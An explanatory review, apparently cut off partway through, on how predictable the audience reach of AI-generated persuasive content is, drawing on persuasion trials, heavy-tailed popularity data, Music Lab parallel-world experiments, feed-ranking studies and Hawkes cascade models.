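# How predictable is the real-world reach of AI-generated persuasive or viral content?

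## What reach is and what it means to predict it

The reach of a post, video or message is the number of distinct people to whom a platform or sender shows it. Reach is separate from persuasive effect, which is the average change in attitude or behaviour among people who see a message, compared with people who don't. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write persuasive text cheaply on almost any subject, and researchers have measured its effect in many randomised trials. In these trials, the researchers set the reach themselves by recruiting participants, usually paying them, and showing them the message.

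Outside the laboratory, content has no guaranteed audience. How many people see a post depends on the account that publishes it, the platform's ranking algorithm (the software that chooses what each user sees), what other users have visibly liked or shared, and chance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. Cheaper text therefore does not lead directly to a larger audience, and judging what AI-written persuasion can do in practice requires a way to forecast reach. Much of the research on such forecasts predates today's models and deals with songs, photographs and tweets made by people.

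### Reach, attention and effect

The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion in 1992 as two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, applied the division to AI and argued that almost all earlier work had measured acceptance alone. Receiving has two parts of its own, because a post can pass across a screen while the user looks at something else. Total impact is then a product of three terms:

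*impact = people reached × share who attend × effect per attentive person*

If a hypothetical message raises support for a policy by 3 percentage points and everyone who sees it reads it, it changes 30 minds at a reach of 1,000 and 30,000 at a reach of 1,000,000. If only one person in ten reads it, those figures fall to 3 and 3,000. If the trial that measured the effect was imprecise and the true effect could be anywhere from 2 to 4 points, the impact at a reach of a million, with everyone reading, is between 20,000 and 40,000 people, a factor of two. A forecast of reach that is wrong by a factor of a hundred makes the estimate of impact wrong by the same factor, even if the trial measured the effect precisely.

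The share of people who pay attention can be very small. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a persuasive chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (about 0.9%) held a conversation in which they made at least two statements. The researchers had earlier found a 5-point effect in a survey experiment, measured about a month after the conversation. An effect of that size would change fewer than four minds among the 73 users.

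The effect term is also uncertain outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues asked twelve academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in their survey experiment would remain if it were shown as a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. The product therefore has another large unknown besides reach, but reach is the one that persuasion trials omit by design.

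A study of Facebook during the COVID-19 vaccine rollout shows that content with a larger effect per view can have a much smaller reach. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand showed survey participants the headlines of 130 vaccine stories and measured the change in their intention to get vaccinated. They extrapolated the results to 13,206 widely viewed links and combined each link's estimated effect with its audience on Facebook. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where two of the researchers worked, stories flagged by fact-checkers as misinformation did more harm per view but drew only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. Unflagged sceptical stories lowered vaccination intentions 46 times as much in total. One headline from a mainstream newspaper drew 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged items together. *Study*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease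 centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the estimated fall in vaccination intentions per user as 2.28 percentage points for the unflagged material and 0.05 for the flagged. The researchers predicted the effect of most links rather than measuring it, but the predictions would have to be very wrong to reverse a 46-fold gap.

### Heavy tails

Reach is harder to forecast because audience size varies greatly from post to post. In nearly every dataset researchers have examined, outcomes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large values make up much of the total. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (Steel, Ruths and colleagues, 2025) covers almost every post still available from a single hour in April 2024, about 5.2 million posts. The mean was 2,533 views, while the most common count was around 100. The mean number of comments was 4.92 and the median was zero.

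Samples drawn in other ways have the same shape. *SILC* (2026), a study of how to deliver short videos efficiently, gathered play counts for 2.65 million TikTok videos from the viewing histories of 100 users, and they too followed a Pareto curve, a standard mathematical form for a heavy tail. Shulman, Sharma and Cosley (2016), in *Predictability of Popularity*, compared four older platforms and counted "adoptions", meaning the number of users who endorsed or shared an item:

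| Platform | What counts as an adoption | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | tweeting a link | 41.8 | 1 | 82,507 |
| Goodreads | rating a book | 21.4 | 1 | 88,027 |
| Last.fm | "loving" a song | 7.6 | 1 | 11,062 |
| Flickr | favouriting a photo | 3.0 | 1 | 2,762 |

Strictly, reach is the number of distinct people who saw an item. Platforms seldom publish that number, so researchers use views, likes or reshares instead. Many studies look at cascades. A cascade is an original post and all the reshares that descend from it, and its size is the number of reshares. A large cascade usually means a large reach, but a post from an account with millions of followers can reach many people with hardly any reshares.

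When reach is heavy-tailed, a forecast can be right on average and wrong about nearly every item. Imagine 1,000 posts from similar accounts, of which 990 reach 100 people each and ten reach 100,000 each. A forecaster who predicts the average, 1,099, for every post gets the total exactly right, but the prediction is eleven times too high for 990 posts and about ninety times too low for the other ten. Those ten account for 91% of the audience, so to do better, the forecaster has to identify them in advance.

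### Before posting and after the first hours

How well anyone can predict an item's reach depends heavily on when they make the forecast. Prediction before posting, called "ex ante", uses only what the forecaster can know before the item goes out: the text, the account, its followers and its record. Prediction after early observation, or "peeking", also uses the item's spread in its first minutes or hours. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, compare peeking to forecasting a film's total box office from its opening weekend. That forecast is often good, and it comes early enough for a distributor to adjust the marketing but too late to help someone decide which film to make.

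Peeking at an item's early spread helps mainly because items that spread fast at first tend to keep spreading. Shulman and colleagues used the first five adoptions of each item to predict whether it would end up in the more popular half. On Twitter they were right up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the average speed of those five adoptions contributed more to the forecast than all the non-timing features combined. When they compared only items that had started equally fast, accuracy fell below 65% on every platform. Early speed may reflect real appeal, but it may also be self-fulfilling, since platforms display what is already popular.

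More recent data show the same pattern. *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* (Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty, 2025) tracked 46,578 memes, of which roughly one in twenty counted as viral. Forecasts were scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing would therefore score about 0.05. The best model scored 0.43 after 30 minutes of observation and 0.80 after seven hours. Models given only the meme's content levelled off at a low score. At 30 minutes the forecast relied mostly on information about the author and the community, and later on how fast votes and comments were arriving.

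A developer that tests a model before release has no first half-hour of data to look at, because the posts do not exist yet. It has to predict reach before posting, which is especially hard because it does not know which accounts will publish the model's output or to whom. Current evaluations mostly do not attempt this. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 participants. They chose to focus on the model's behaviour because evaluators can capture it reliably before deployment. Their experiments cover one-to-one conversations, and they state that they did not assess the use of a model to write material for influence campaigns. An evaluation of this kind helps estimate the effect term of the product, but not reach.

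### R² and the balance of skill and luck

To compare forecasts, researchers need a common score. A widely used one is R², the share of the variance in outcomes for which a forecast accounts:

*R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the average outcome)*

A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, while predicting the average for every item, as in the example of the 1,000 posts, gives an R² of 0. Martin and colleagues prefer R² to other measures because it has no units, so it can be compared across platforms and periods, and because it doesn't require deciding what counts as a success. When sizes are heavy-tailed, however, squaring the errors lets a handful of enormous items dominate the score. Some researchers therefore take logarithms of the sizes first, so that a miss by a factor of ten counts the same for a small post as for a large one. R² values calculated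 from raw sizes are not comparable with those calculated from logarithms.

What is the highest R² that any forecaster could reach? Martin and colleagues built a simple model around that question. They write the success *s* of an item as

*s = f(q) + ε*

Here *q* is the item's quality, *f(q)* is the average success of items of that quality, and *ε* is luck, a random term that averages zero and is unrelated to quality. "Quality" (they also say "skill") is a broad word in this model. It covers every stable attribute that helps an item succeed, including its appeal to a particular audience at a particular time, and in their work on Twitter it extends to the user who posts it. They then define *F* as the fraction of the variance that remains once quality is known:

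*F = E[Var(S|Q)] ÷ Var(S) = 1 − R²*

Var(S|Q) is the variance of outcomes among items of the same quality, E[ ] averages that variance over all levels of quality, and Var(S) is the variance across all items. The second equality holds because the best forecast for an item of known quality is the average outcome at that quality, *f(q)*. The forecast's errors come only from luck, so luck's share of the variance equals the share the forecast leaves unexplained.

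Suppose, for example, that half of all posts are weak and half are strong. Weak posts get either 0 or 20 reshares, with equal chances, and strong posts get either 20 or 40. The variance within each group is 100 and the variance over all posts is 200, so *F* is 0.5. A forecaster who knew the quality of every post perfectly would have an R² of 0.5. It is also hard to infer quality from reshares, because a post with 20 could be an unlucky strong one or a lucky weak one.

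Martin and colleagues took the contrast between skill and luck from Michael Mauboussin, who places tennis near the skill end and roulette at the luck end. *F* is close to 0 in a pure "skill world", where anyone who can measure quality can predict success, and close to 1 in a pure "luck world", where the best available forecast for every item is the average.

Real forecasters never observe *q*, so they rely on stand-ins such as follower counts, topics and past results, and they have to guess the form of *f*. A low R² can therefore mean that the stand-ins are poor, or that outcomes are inherently unpredictable and would vary just as much even if the item, the audience and the starting conditions were the same. Martin and colleagues' best forecast for Twitter content before it was posted left more than half the variance unexplained, which either cause, or both, could explain.

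Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, argue that better data and models are worth the effort when predictive performance is far below the theoretical limit. When it is already near the limit, they suggest working on interventions that do not rely on accurate prediction. For AI-written propaganda, watching posts as they begin to spread would then be a better use of effort than refining a score that a model receives before release.

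Researchers cannot easily separate the two explanations using ordinary platform records, because each post has only one history. They need repeated runs, either in simulations or in experiments such as the Music Lab, an online song market that ran in several parallel worlds, each with the same songs and similar people but no contact with the others.

### Three things a forecast can be about

Much of the disagreement over whether reach is predictable arises because studies use the same term for different forecasts. They may predict how far one item spreads, whether it passes some threshold, or the total reach of many items. Some work on "virality" has a different aim. *Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (2026), for instance, models the shape of a post's growth curve on X once its scale is given, but does not predict the final size.

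Size is the hardest of the three to predict. Predicting whether a post will pass a threshold looks easier, partly because a useless forecast can still be highly accurate. Fewer than 3% of the cascades in Martin and colleagues' Twitter data reached ten retweets, so a forecaster who always says "no" is right more than 97% of the time without identifying any that did. Researchers also choose different thresholds. Dogan and colleagues list earlier studies that defined viral posts as the top 5%, or as those in the top 20% for both votes and comments, and one that tried cut-offs from 1% to 25%.

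Hofman and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They used one month of tweets and one simple model, which forecast a cascade's size from the author's past results. They varied the task, the score and the thresholds for leaving out unpopular posts or counting a post as a success. A researcher who computed R² on the whole dataset would have concluded that 60% of the variance could not be explained. Another could have used a subset, measured how often the model ranked a successful item above an unsuccessful one, and just as validly called the same forecasts extremely accurate.

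The total reach of many posts is the easiest to predict, because luck partly cancels out. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter study, by Bakshy and others, whose model had an R² of about 0.34 for individual cascades and about 0.98 when predicted sizes were compared with actual sizes on average. The total is arguably what matters most when assessing a model that may write millions of posts.

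Heavy tails slow the cancelling, however. In the earlier example, each post reaches 100 people but has a one in a hundred chance of reaching 100,000. A campaign of 100 such posts can expect a combined audience of about 110,000, but there is a 37% chance that none of them is a hit and the combined audience is only 10,000. With 10,000 posts, the total typically lands within about 10% of its expected value. These figures assume that the posts succeed or fail independently. Posts from one campaign share accounts and topics, and a platform may remove them all on the same day, so the real total varies more than it would if they were independent. The combined audience also counts a person once for every post they see, so the campaign reaches fewer distinct people than the total.

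## Experiments that run the same market several times

When each item's history runs only once, luck is hard to tell apart from unmeasured quality. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) illustrates the problem with an imagined argument about Harry Potter. Eight publishers rejected the first book, so a sceptic might attribute its success to luck. A fan can always reply that readers wanted the book and the publishers misjudged them. Settling the argument would require rerunning history several times from the day of publication.

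Parallel-world experiments run the same market several times on a small scale. An item has the same quality in every world, so differences in its success can come only from chance: who happened to arrive, in what order, and whom they copied. Researchers can therefore measure luck without first measuring quality.

### The Music Lab

Hit songs are many times more successful than average songs, yet experts routinely fail to pick them in advance. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested whether this happens because people copy one another and so amplify chance early differences in popularity. Another theory is that small differences in quality turn into large differences in success, since everyone can buy the best product for about the price of a mediocre one. That would explain the inequality but not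 the unpredictability, because anyone who could measure quality could predict the hits.

The researchers built a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them free. Between October 2004 and March 2005 it drew 14,341 participants, mostly through a website popular with American teenagers. To check that the bands were unknown, the researchers showed the list to a student-radio DJ and a music editor, neither of whom recognised any of the bands or songs.

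The site assigned visitors at random. A fifth entered an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were split evenly among eight influence worlds, where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. Each influence world had about 700 people, and the independent condition had about 1,400.

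The researchers ran this design twice. In experiment 1, the site showed the songs in a grid and shuffled them for each visitor, so a song's popularity did not affect its position. In experiment 2, the site showed the songs in a single column. In the influence worlds, it sorted this column by downloads, so a song's popularity determined its position as well as the download count beside it.

### Measuring inequality and unpredictability

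Salganik and colleagues defined a song's success as its market share *m*, its downloads divided by all downloads in that world. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists also use for incomes:

*G = (sum of |mᵢ − mⱼ| over all songs i and j) ÷ (2 × S × sum of all shares)*

*S* is the number of songs, and the shares in one world add up to 1. *G* is 0 if every song has the same share and approaches 1 if a single song has the entire market.

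The unpredictability of song *i* is the average difference in its market share between two worlds:

*uᵢ = (sum of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k) ÷ (number of pairs)*

*U = average of uᵢ over all songs*

Eight worlds make 28 pairs. A smaller invented market, with three songs and three worlds, is enough to see how the two measures differ:

| Song | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Differences between worlds (1–2, 1–3, 2–3) | *u* |
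|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3, 0, 0.3 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.13 |

*U* is the average of the last column, about 0.22. The Gini coefficient is 0.33 in all three worlds, because in each one the three songs have 60%, 30% and 10% of the market. An analyst with data from only one of these worlds could describe the inequality exactly but could not know that song B came first in one world and last in another.

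The independent condition had only one world, so the researchers randomly split its participants in half, compared the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times. In the table, the Gini coefficients and listening rates come from Salganik and Watts, and the unpredictability values come from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), a reanalysis of the data.

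| | Experiment 1 (shuffled grid) | Experiment 2 (list sorted by downloads) |
|---|---|---|
| Gini, independent condition | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini, influence worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Unpredictability, independent condition | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Unpredictability, influence worlds | 0.008 | 0.0127 |
| Chance that a visitor to an influence world played its top song | about 20% | almost 50% |
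| Chance that the visitor played a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |

With 48 songs, the average market share is about 0.021, so a song's share in the sorted list differed between two worlds by about 60% of the average share. Some difference would appear even without influence, because each world had only about 800 to 1,000 downloads. If two groups of people each made 1,000 downloads at random from 48 equally appealing songs, a song's share would typically differ between them by about 0.005, close to the values for the independent condition. The extra unpredictability in the influence worlds comes from people seeing one another's choices.

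In both experiments, the influence worlds were significantly more unequal and more unpredictable than the independent condition. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the experiment that sorted the songs by downloads than in the other, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Salganik and Watts put the probability of a difference that large arising by chance at about 6%.

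Quality, which Salganik and colleagues measured by a song's share in the independent condition, still mattered. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs also had the least predictable market shares. A forecaster could therefore identify likely failures more easily than predict how large a success would be. This is a problem when a few large successes make up most of the audience.

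### What a test audience can forecast

A record company might play songs to a test audience before releasing them, much as researchers test a persuasive message on recruited participants. Salganik and Watts used their data to estimate how much such a test would help. They measured a forecaster's error by adding up the absolute differences between each song's predicted and actual market share, which gives a total between 0 and 2. In the influence worlds of experiment 2, a forecaster who knew nothing and gave every song an equal share would have had an error of 0.77. One who used the results of the independent condition would have had an error of 0.65, only 16% lower.

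The unpredictability figure for experiment 2 implies that watching one influence world from beginning to end would have reduced the error in forecasting another, with the same songs and the same kind of listeners, by only about a fifth. The figure is a difference of 0.0127 per song, which adds up to about 0.61 over 48 songs.

Averaging over many worlds helps much more. The songs' average ranks over the eight influence worlds of experiment 1 correlated at 0.93 with their average ranks in experiment 2. Ranks are easier to match than market shares, but the correlation is also high because luck cancels out in the averages. A real release happens only once, so a forecaster who knows the average outcome exactly can still be badly wrong about the actual one.

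Salganik and Watts also ran a third experiment, with 2,930 people who were older and more international. It had one independent condition and two influence worlds, both of which sorted songs by downloads. Influence again increased inequality and unpredictability, though this audience liked different songs. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight influence worlds of experiment 2, but finished fifth and sixth in the two new ones. Success with one audience was almost useless for predicting success with the other. Compared with assuming equal shares for all songs, using an influence world from experiment 3 to predict one in experiment 2 reduced the error by 2%, while predicting in the opposite direction increased it by 3%.

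A test on the right audience reduced the error by 38% here, more than in experiment 2. The new participants in the influence worlds listened to about seven songs each, twice as many as before, and unpredictability appeared to be lower. The researchers suspect that the extra listening kept good songs from going unnoticed. They call these forecasting results suggestive because they had not designed the experiments to study forecasting.

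### False popularity

If early popularity attracts more popularity, false popularity should too, and campaigns that buy likes or run fake accounts rely on this. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested it in another version of the music market, with 12,207 participants. They let real download counts build up, then inverted them for some of the later visitors, so that the most popular song swapped counts with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least, and so on.

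The false ranking became partly true for most songs. Those that merely appeared popular attracted real downloads, and those that had lost their counts attracted fewer, but the very best songs recovered their popularity in the long run. The inversion also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity. Visitors downloaded fewer songs overall, probably because the false counts led them to songs they didn't care for and they left without trying the better ones.

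A much smaller push can affect votes on a real website. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Lev Muchnik and colleagues on a site similar to Reddit, where they randomly gave more than 100,000 new comments a starting vote of plus one, minus one or nothing. Later users were more likely to upvote comments that had started with an extra point, apparently going along with the unearned praise. Comments that had started a point down drew more downvotes but also more upvotes, apparently because users were correcting unfair criticism. These comments ended up slightly ahead of untouched ones, but the difference was not significant.

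### AI-generated animals

Songs are a special case because visitors have to choose one by its title before hearing it. Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021), in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, repeated the Music Lab with images, which people take in at once. Their website, Meet the Ganimals, used an image-generating model to blend animal species into hybrids, such as a cross between a hammerhead shark and a macaw. Nobody could have seen these creatures before, so the researchers did not need to screen out familiar ones the way the Music Lab's researchers had screened out familiar bands.

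Visitors could breed new animals and vote for those they liked. The site assigned each visitor to one of 16 worlds, with four worlds for each of four designs. Each design showed the animals either in a ranked list or in a "cloud" that displayed all of them together, and either hid the votes or displayed them as numbers and made popular animals larger. From April to June 2020, 549 people cast 2,370 votes for 434 animals.

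Displaying the votes raised the Gini coefficient by 0.077, from a baseline of about 0.62. The cloud layout raised it by a further 0.066, perhaps because the software tended to place large, popular animals near the centre of the screen. Displaying the votes also raised unpredictability by 0.010, from a baseline of 0.016, while the layout made no detectable difference. The worlds also diverged in the kind of animal that did well. In most worlds, participants came to favour creatures with a head, eyes and a nose, but in several worlds with visible votes they favoured underwater creatures that had none of these. The evidence that visible votes increased this divergence was mixed, with a significant effect on one measure, a borderline effect on a second and none on a third.

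The inequality result is the more reliable of the two main findings because Epstein and colleagues preregistered it, publishing their hypothesis and analysis plan beforehand. They had planned for about 1,000 participants, but the site got less press attention than expected during the pandemic and they stopped early. They say they had not looked at any results before stopping. They also changed their measure of unpredictability. The plan covered only the 47 animals that every world started with, but 71% of the engagement went to animals that visitors had added, so they included those and left out animals with no votes.

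Other features of the design make the unpredictability result harder to interpret. Each world averaged only 34 voters and about 148 votes. The statistical test treated 24 pairs of worlds as separate observations even though each world belonged to three pairs, so the result looks more certain than it is. The worlds also came to contain different animals, so some of the differences between them may reflect which animals were available. The worlds with hidden votes were not fully independent, because earlier votes helped decide which 60 animals a visitor saw. If this changed the measured effect of displaying votes, it probably made it too small.

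### List position and popularity counts

In experiment 2 of the Music Lab, visitors might have copied one another because they read the download counts, or they might have just clicked on whatever was at the top. Hiding the counts on a platform would reduce the role of luck if people respond to the counts, but would achieve little if they respond to position.

Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, separated the two. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look through 100 science stories and vote for those they found interesting. Some participants saw the stories in random order without vote counts. From their votes the researchers estimated the two parts of a simple formula:

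*chance of a vote = chance of viewing a story at that position × appeal of the story*

A story at the top of the list received about five times as much attention as one in the middle. The researchers then used the formula to predict the votes each story would get in other groups if counts had no effect, and compared these with the actual votes. After allowing for position and appeal, stories in the top quarter for displayed votes received about twice as many votes as those in the bottom quarter. The corresponding ratio was about four for position and three for appeal.

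They also ran two parallel worlds for each way of ordering the list. When every visitor saw the same fixed order, votes in the two worlds had a correlation of 0.87 without counts displayed and 0.90 with them. When the most recently voted story moved to the top, the correlation was 0.78 without counts and 0.63 with them. Displaying counts made no significant difference to how well outcomes repeated, but with two worlds per condition, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

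The fixed order gave the most repeatable outcomes, and someone who knew that order could have forecast the winners well without reading any of the stories. Under this order, the correlation between a story's votes and its appeal was only 0.45 without vote counts and 0.34 with them, compared with almost 0.8 when the more recent votes decided the order.

Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, went further and argued that influence need not make a market unpredictable at all. They recruited 1,621 people through Google advertisements and showed them ten science stories, of which each person could read and recommend one. The study had 16 worlds, four for each of four arrangements:

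| Order of the stories | Popularity displayed? | Average share of the top story | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of recommendations | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| By estimated quality | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| By estimated quality | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random for each visitor | No | 19% | 0.35 |

"Quality" here means the share of a story's readers who recommended it. When the site ranked stories by recommendations, a different story won in each of the four worlds. In two of them, the winner was a low-quality story that had been the first to receive a recommendation. When the site ranked stories by quality and displayed their popularity, the same two high-quality stories shared the top places in all four worlds, and unpredictability was significantly lower.

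The experiment supports the claim that the ranking rule matters a great deal, but it cannot isolate the effect of the counts, because the researchers never ranked stories by popularity with the counts hidden. They also calculated quality from readers in all 16 worlds together, so every quality-ranked world had the same order at any given moment. Sharing a ranking tends to make worlds agree, and a real platform has no parallel copies to supply such data. The tests also had little statistical power, with about 100 people per world. Abeliuk and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 16 worlds per arrangement, instead of four, to detect a difference of the size they saw between the quality ranking with counts and the random order.

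Position, too, can explain only part of the unpredictability. In experiment 1 of the Music Lab, the site shuffled the songs for each visitor, and displaying download counts still raised unpredictability from 0.005 to 0.008. In experiment 2, which sorted the songs by downloads, it reached 0.0127. If the two experiments are comparable, counts alone caused a little over a third of the total increase, and sorting caused the rest.

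### Choosing what to try

Krumme and colleagues used the Music Lab data to study two decisions separately: which song a visitor chose to play, and whether the visitor downloaded it after hearing it. In their analysis, the download counts affected only which songs visitors played.

This can explain why influence sometimes disappears. Epstein and colleagues describe a Music Lab experiment by Marzia Antenore and co-authors with only ten songs, held in a supervised computer room. It found no evidence of social influence. Participants had enough time to try all ten songs, so they didn't need a shortcut. The same account fits the Music Lab's third experiment, where participants listened longer and outcomes were apparently less unpredictable. Salganik and colleagues chose 48 songs because no more would fit legibly on a screen, and they conjectured that more songs would have increased both inequality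 and unpredictability.

Hogg and Lerman, however, found that showing vote counts also affected the later decision to vote. When people clicked through to a full story, they voted for it 50% of the time if counts were hidden and 66% of the time if counts were visible. The increase held when comparing the same stories with and without counts, so it did not come merely from people opening better stories. People also put in less effort when they could see the counts, spending about 20% less time on the task.

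Music Lab visitors chose songs to keep for themselves, while readers in Hogg and Lerman's study recommended stories to others. Sharing a post is closer to recommending, and other users can see it. Influence on social media may therefore affect what people pass on as well as what they look at. If so, the Music Lab results would understate its effect on reshares.

### How long early luck lasts

An accidental lead matters less if it fades. Krumme and colleagues studied the long run with a model related to the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The proportion of red balls settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and the early draws largely decide where.

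In the model, the chance that a visitor plays a song is proportional to

*visibility of its position × (α × appeal of its title + downloads so far)*

and the visitor then downloads it with a fixed probability that depends on the song. The constant α sets how much the title's appeal counts against accumulated downloads. The researchers chose α to match the inequality and unpredictability of the real experiments, which gave 900 for the shuffled grid and 200 for the sorted list. Downloads thus outweighed appeal much sooner in the sorted list.

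The researchers then extended the simulation of experiment 2 from 2,500 plays to 100,000. Without social influence, unpredictability fell close to zero, because large samples average out the differences between individual visitors. With influence, it fell only from 0.012 to 0.0083. A larger audience does not remove the luck in this model because downloads keep growing while the appeal of a title stays fixed, so visitors' own first impressions count for less and less.

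Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that inferior options usually lose their lead because real people give more weight to their own judgement than a permanent lead would allow. For a worse option A to stay ahead of a better option B permanently, the chance that the next person chooses A must at some point be at least as high as the share of earlier people who chose it. If it is lower, each new group shrinks A's lead.

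In his example, only 15% of people would choose A if they didn't know what others had chosen, but by chance 95% of the early choosers picked it. If the next people give equal weight to their own preference and the crowd's, 55% of them choose A, halfway between 15 and 95. If this group is as large as the first, A's overall share falls to 75%. Only 45% of the following group choose A, and A's overall share keeps falling towards 15%.

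Van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier studies in which people faced a popular but inferior option. One was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment of the 1950s, in which participants judged the lengths of lines after hearing actors give an obviously wrong answer. Participants gave the wrong answer 37% of the time when all the actors agreed, and 9% of the time when one actor disagreed with the rest. If only 37% of people adopt an error when support for it is unanimous, the error cannot keep its majority. In the inverted music market, too, the better songs were regaining ground, and still seemed to be doing so when the experiment ended. Van de Rijt then ran an experiment with longer sequences of choices, and the better option eventually took a stable lead in every trial.

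These results fit the earlier finding that false popularity became real for most songs, since a song can be recovering and still be far behind when the experiment stops. How fast it recovers depends partly on how much better it is. If nearly half of people would choose A without any influence, there is little to correct, so A can do well for a long time. A post that gets most of its views within a few days may also stop spreading before its popularity is corrected.

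Preferences may be less settled in politics. In 2019, the sociologist Michael Macy and three co-authors published two parallel-world experiments on political opinion, with several thousand Democrats and Republicans. Participants gave their views on issues that had no established party line, and in some worlds they could see how earlier participants from each party had leaned. The party that favoured a position in one world often opposed it in another. The experiments measured stated opinion rather than reach, but they suggest that the side a new political message appeals to can depend on who takes it up first. If so, a forecaster could not predict that side from a test audience that had never seen other people's reactions.

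### From song lists to ranked feeds

A feed can reproduce the conditions of the sorted song list without displaying any counts. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* notes that recommendation systems often use downloads, followers and engagement as inputs because good measures of quality are hard to obtain. An algorithm that promotes posts with many early likes moves them higher in the feed, even if users never see the number of likes. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of position on a simulated version of Reddit's popular feed. They showed 585 people the same posts in different orders, and posts in lower positions received less engagement.

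The ranking rule may therefore matter more to predictability than whether a platform displays likes. Ranking by total engagement resembles the popularity ranking in Abeliuk and colleagues' study, where a different story won each time. Ranking by engagement per view is closer to the study's quality ranking, which gave more consistent winners. But the system then has to show each new post to enough people to estimate that rate, because an estimate from few views is largely luck.

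Self-correction also depends on people being able to find the unpopular option, and feeds lack this condition. Van de Rijt limits his argument to settings that meet it, and he names unequal media attention and limited shelf space as exceptions. In the Music Lab, a visitor who ignored the counts could scroll down to the least popular of the 48 songs. On a large platform, once the algorithm has stopped showing a post, the people who would have preferred it never get to choose it.

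Personalised feeds make the comparison less certain. In the sorted song list, everyone who arrived at the same moment in one world saw the same order, but a modern feed gives each user a different one. That could limit how far an early accident spreads, or it could create many small markets, each with its own accidents. Salganik and colleagues were also unsure what would happen if visitors could see who had downloaded a song. They thought people might follow others like themselves more closely, which could strengthen or weaken the advantage of early leaders.

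The Music Lab's numbers do not transfer directly to platforms, because the two settings differ in ways that have opposite effects on predictability. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising, critics and the media add to it, and that would make outcomes less predictable. But every song in their market started with no fans and no promotion, while a post on a real platform comes from an account that may have ten followers or ten million. A forecaster who knows the follower count can rule out many of the outcomes that were possible for an unknown song.

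## Hawkes models of how a post spreads

Parallel-world experiments measure how much luck matters in a market, but they cannot forecast how far a particular post will spread. On platforms such as Twitter, researchers can model a cascade event by event, using records of when each reshare happened and how many followers the resharer had. Many of these models are Hawkes processes, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. The statistician Alan Hawkes introduced them in 1971, and seismologists use them because one earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. A reshare similarly makes further reshares more likely by showing the post to new people.

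A Hawkes model forecasts the final size of a cascade and gives the range of sizes that were possible. It can therefore show how much the size would still vary by chance if everything else about the post were known.

### The event rate and the branching factor

Rizoiu, Mishra and colleagues (2018), in *SIR-Hawkes*, write the rate at which events arrive at time *t* as

*λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tⱼ)*

where the sum runs over all events *j* that happened before *t*. The background rate *μ* covers events that no earlier event triggered, such as a reshare by someone who found the post through a news article. The function *φ*, called the kernel, is the extra rate that one event contributes some time after it happens. It normally falls with time, because people lose interest and newer posts push old ones down the feed.

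Suppose the kernel is *φ(t) = 0.5e⁻ᵗ*, with time in hours. Right after a reshare, the rate is higher by 0.5 reshares per hour. An hour later the extra rate is 0.18, and after three hours it is about 0.02. The total area under this curve is 0.5, so one reshare directly causes half a further reshare on average. This area is the branching factor:

*n = ∫ φ(t) dt*

The shape of the kernel determines how quickly a cascade unfolds, and the branching factor *n* determines how large it eventually gets. Each generation of reshares is on average *n* times as large as the one before, so the cascade dies out if *n* is below 1 and can grow explosively if *n* is above 1.

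### How much identical posts would vary

Consider a single post with no background rate. Assume that the number of reshares each event directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for a count of independent events, with mean *n*. Let *T* be the total number of posts in the cascade, including the original. *T* equals 1 plus the sizes of the smaller cascades that the direct reshares start. There are *n* of these on average, and each behaves like the whole, so

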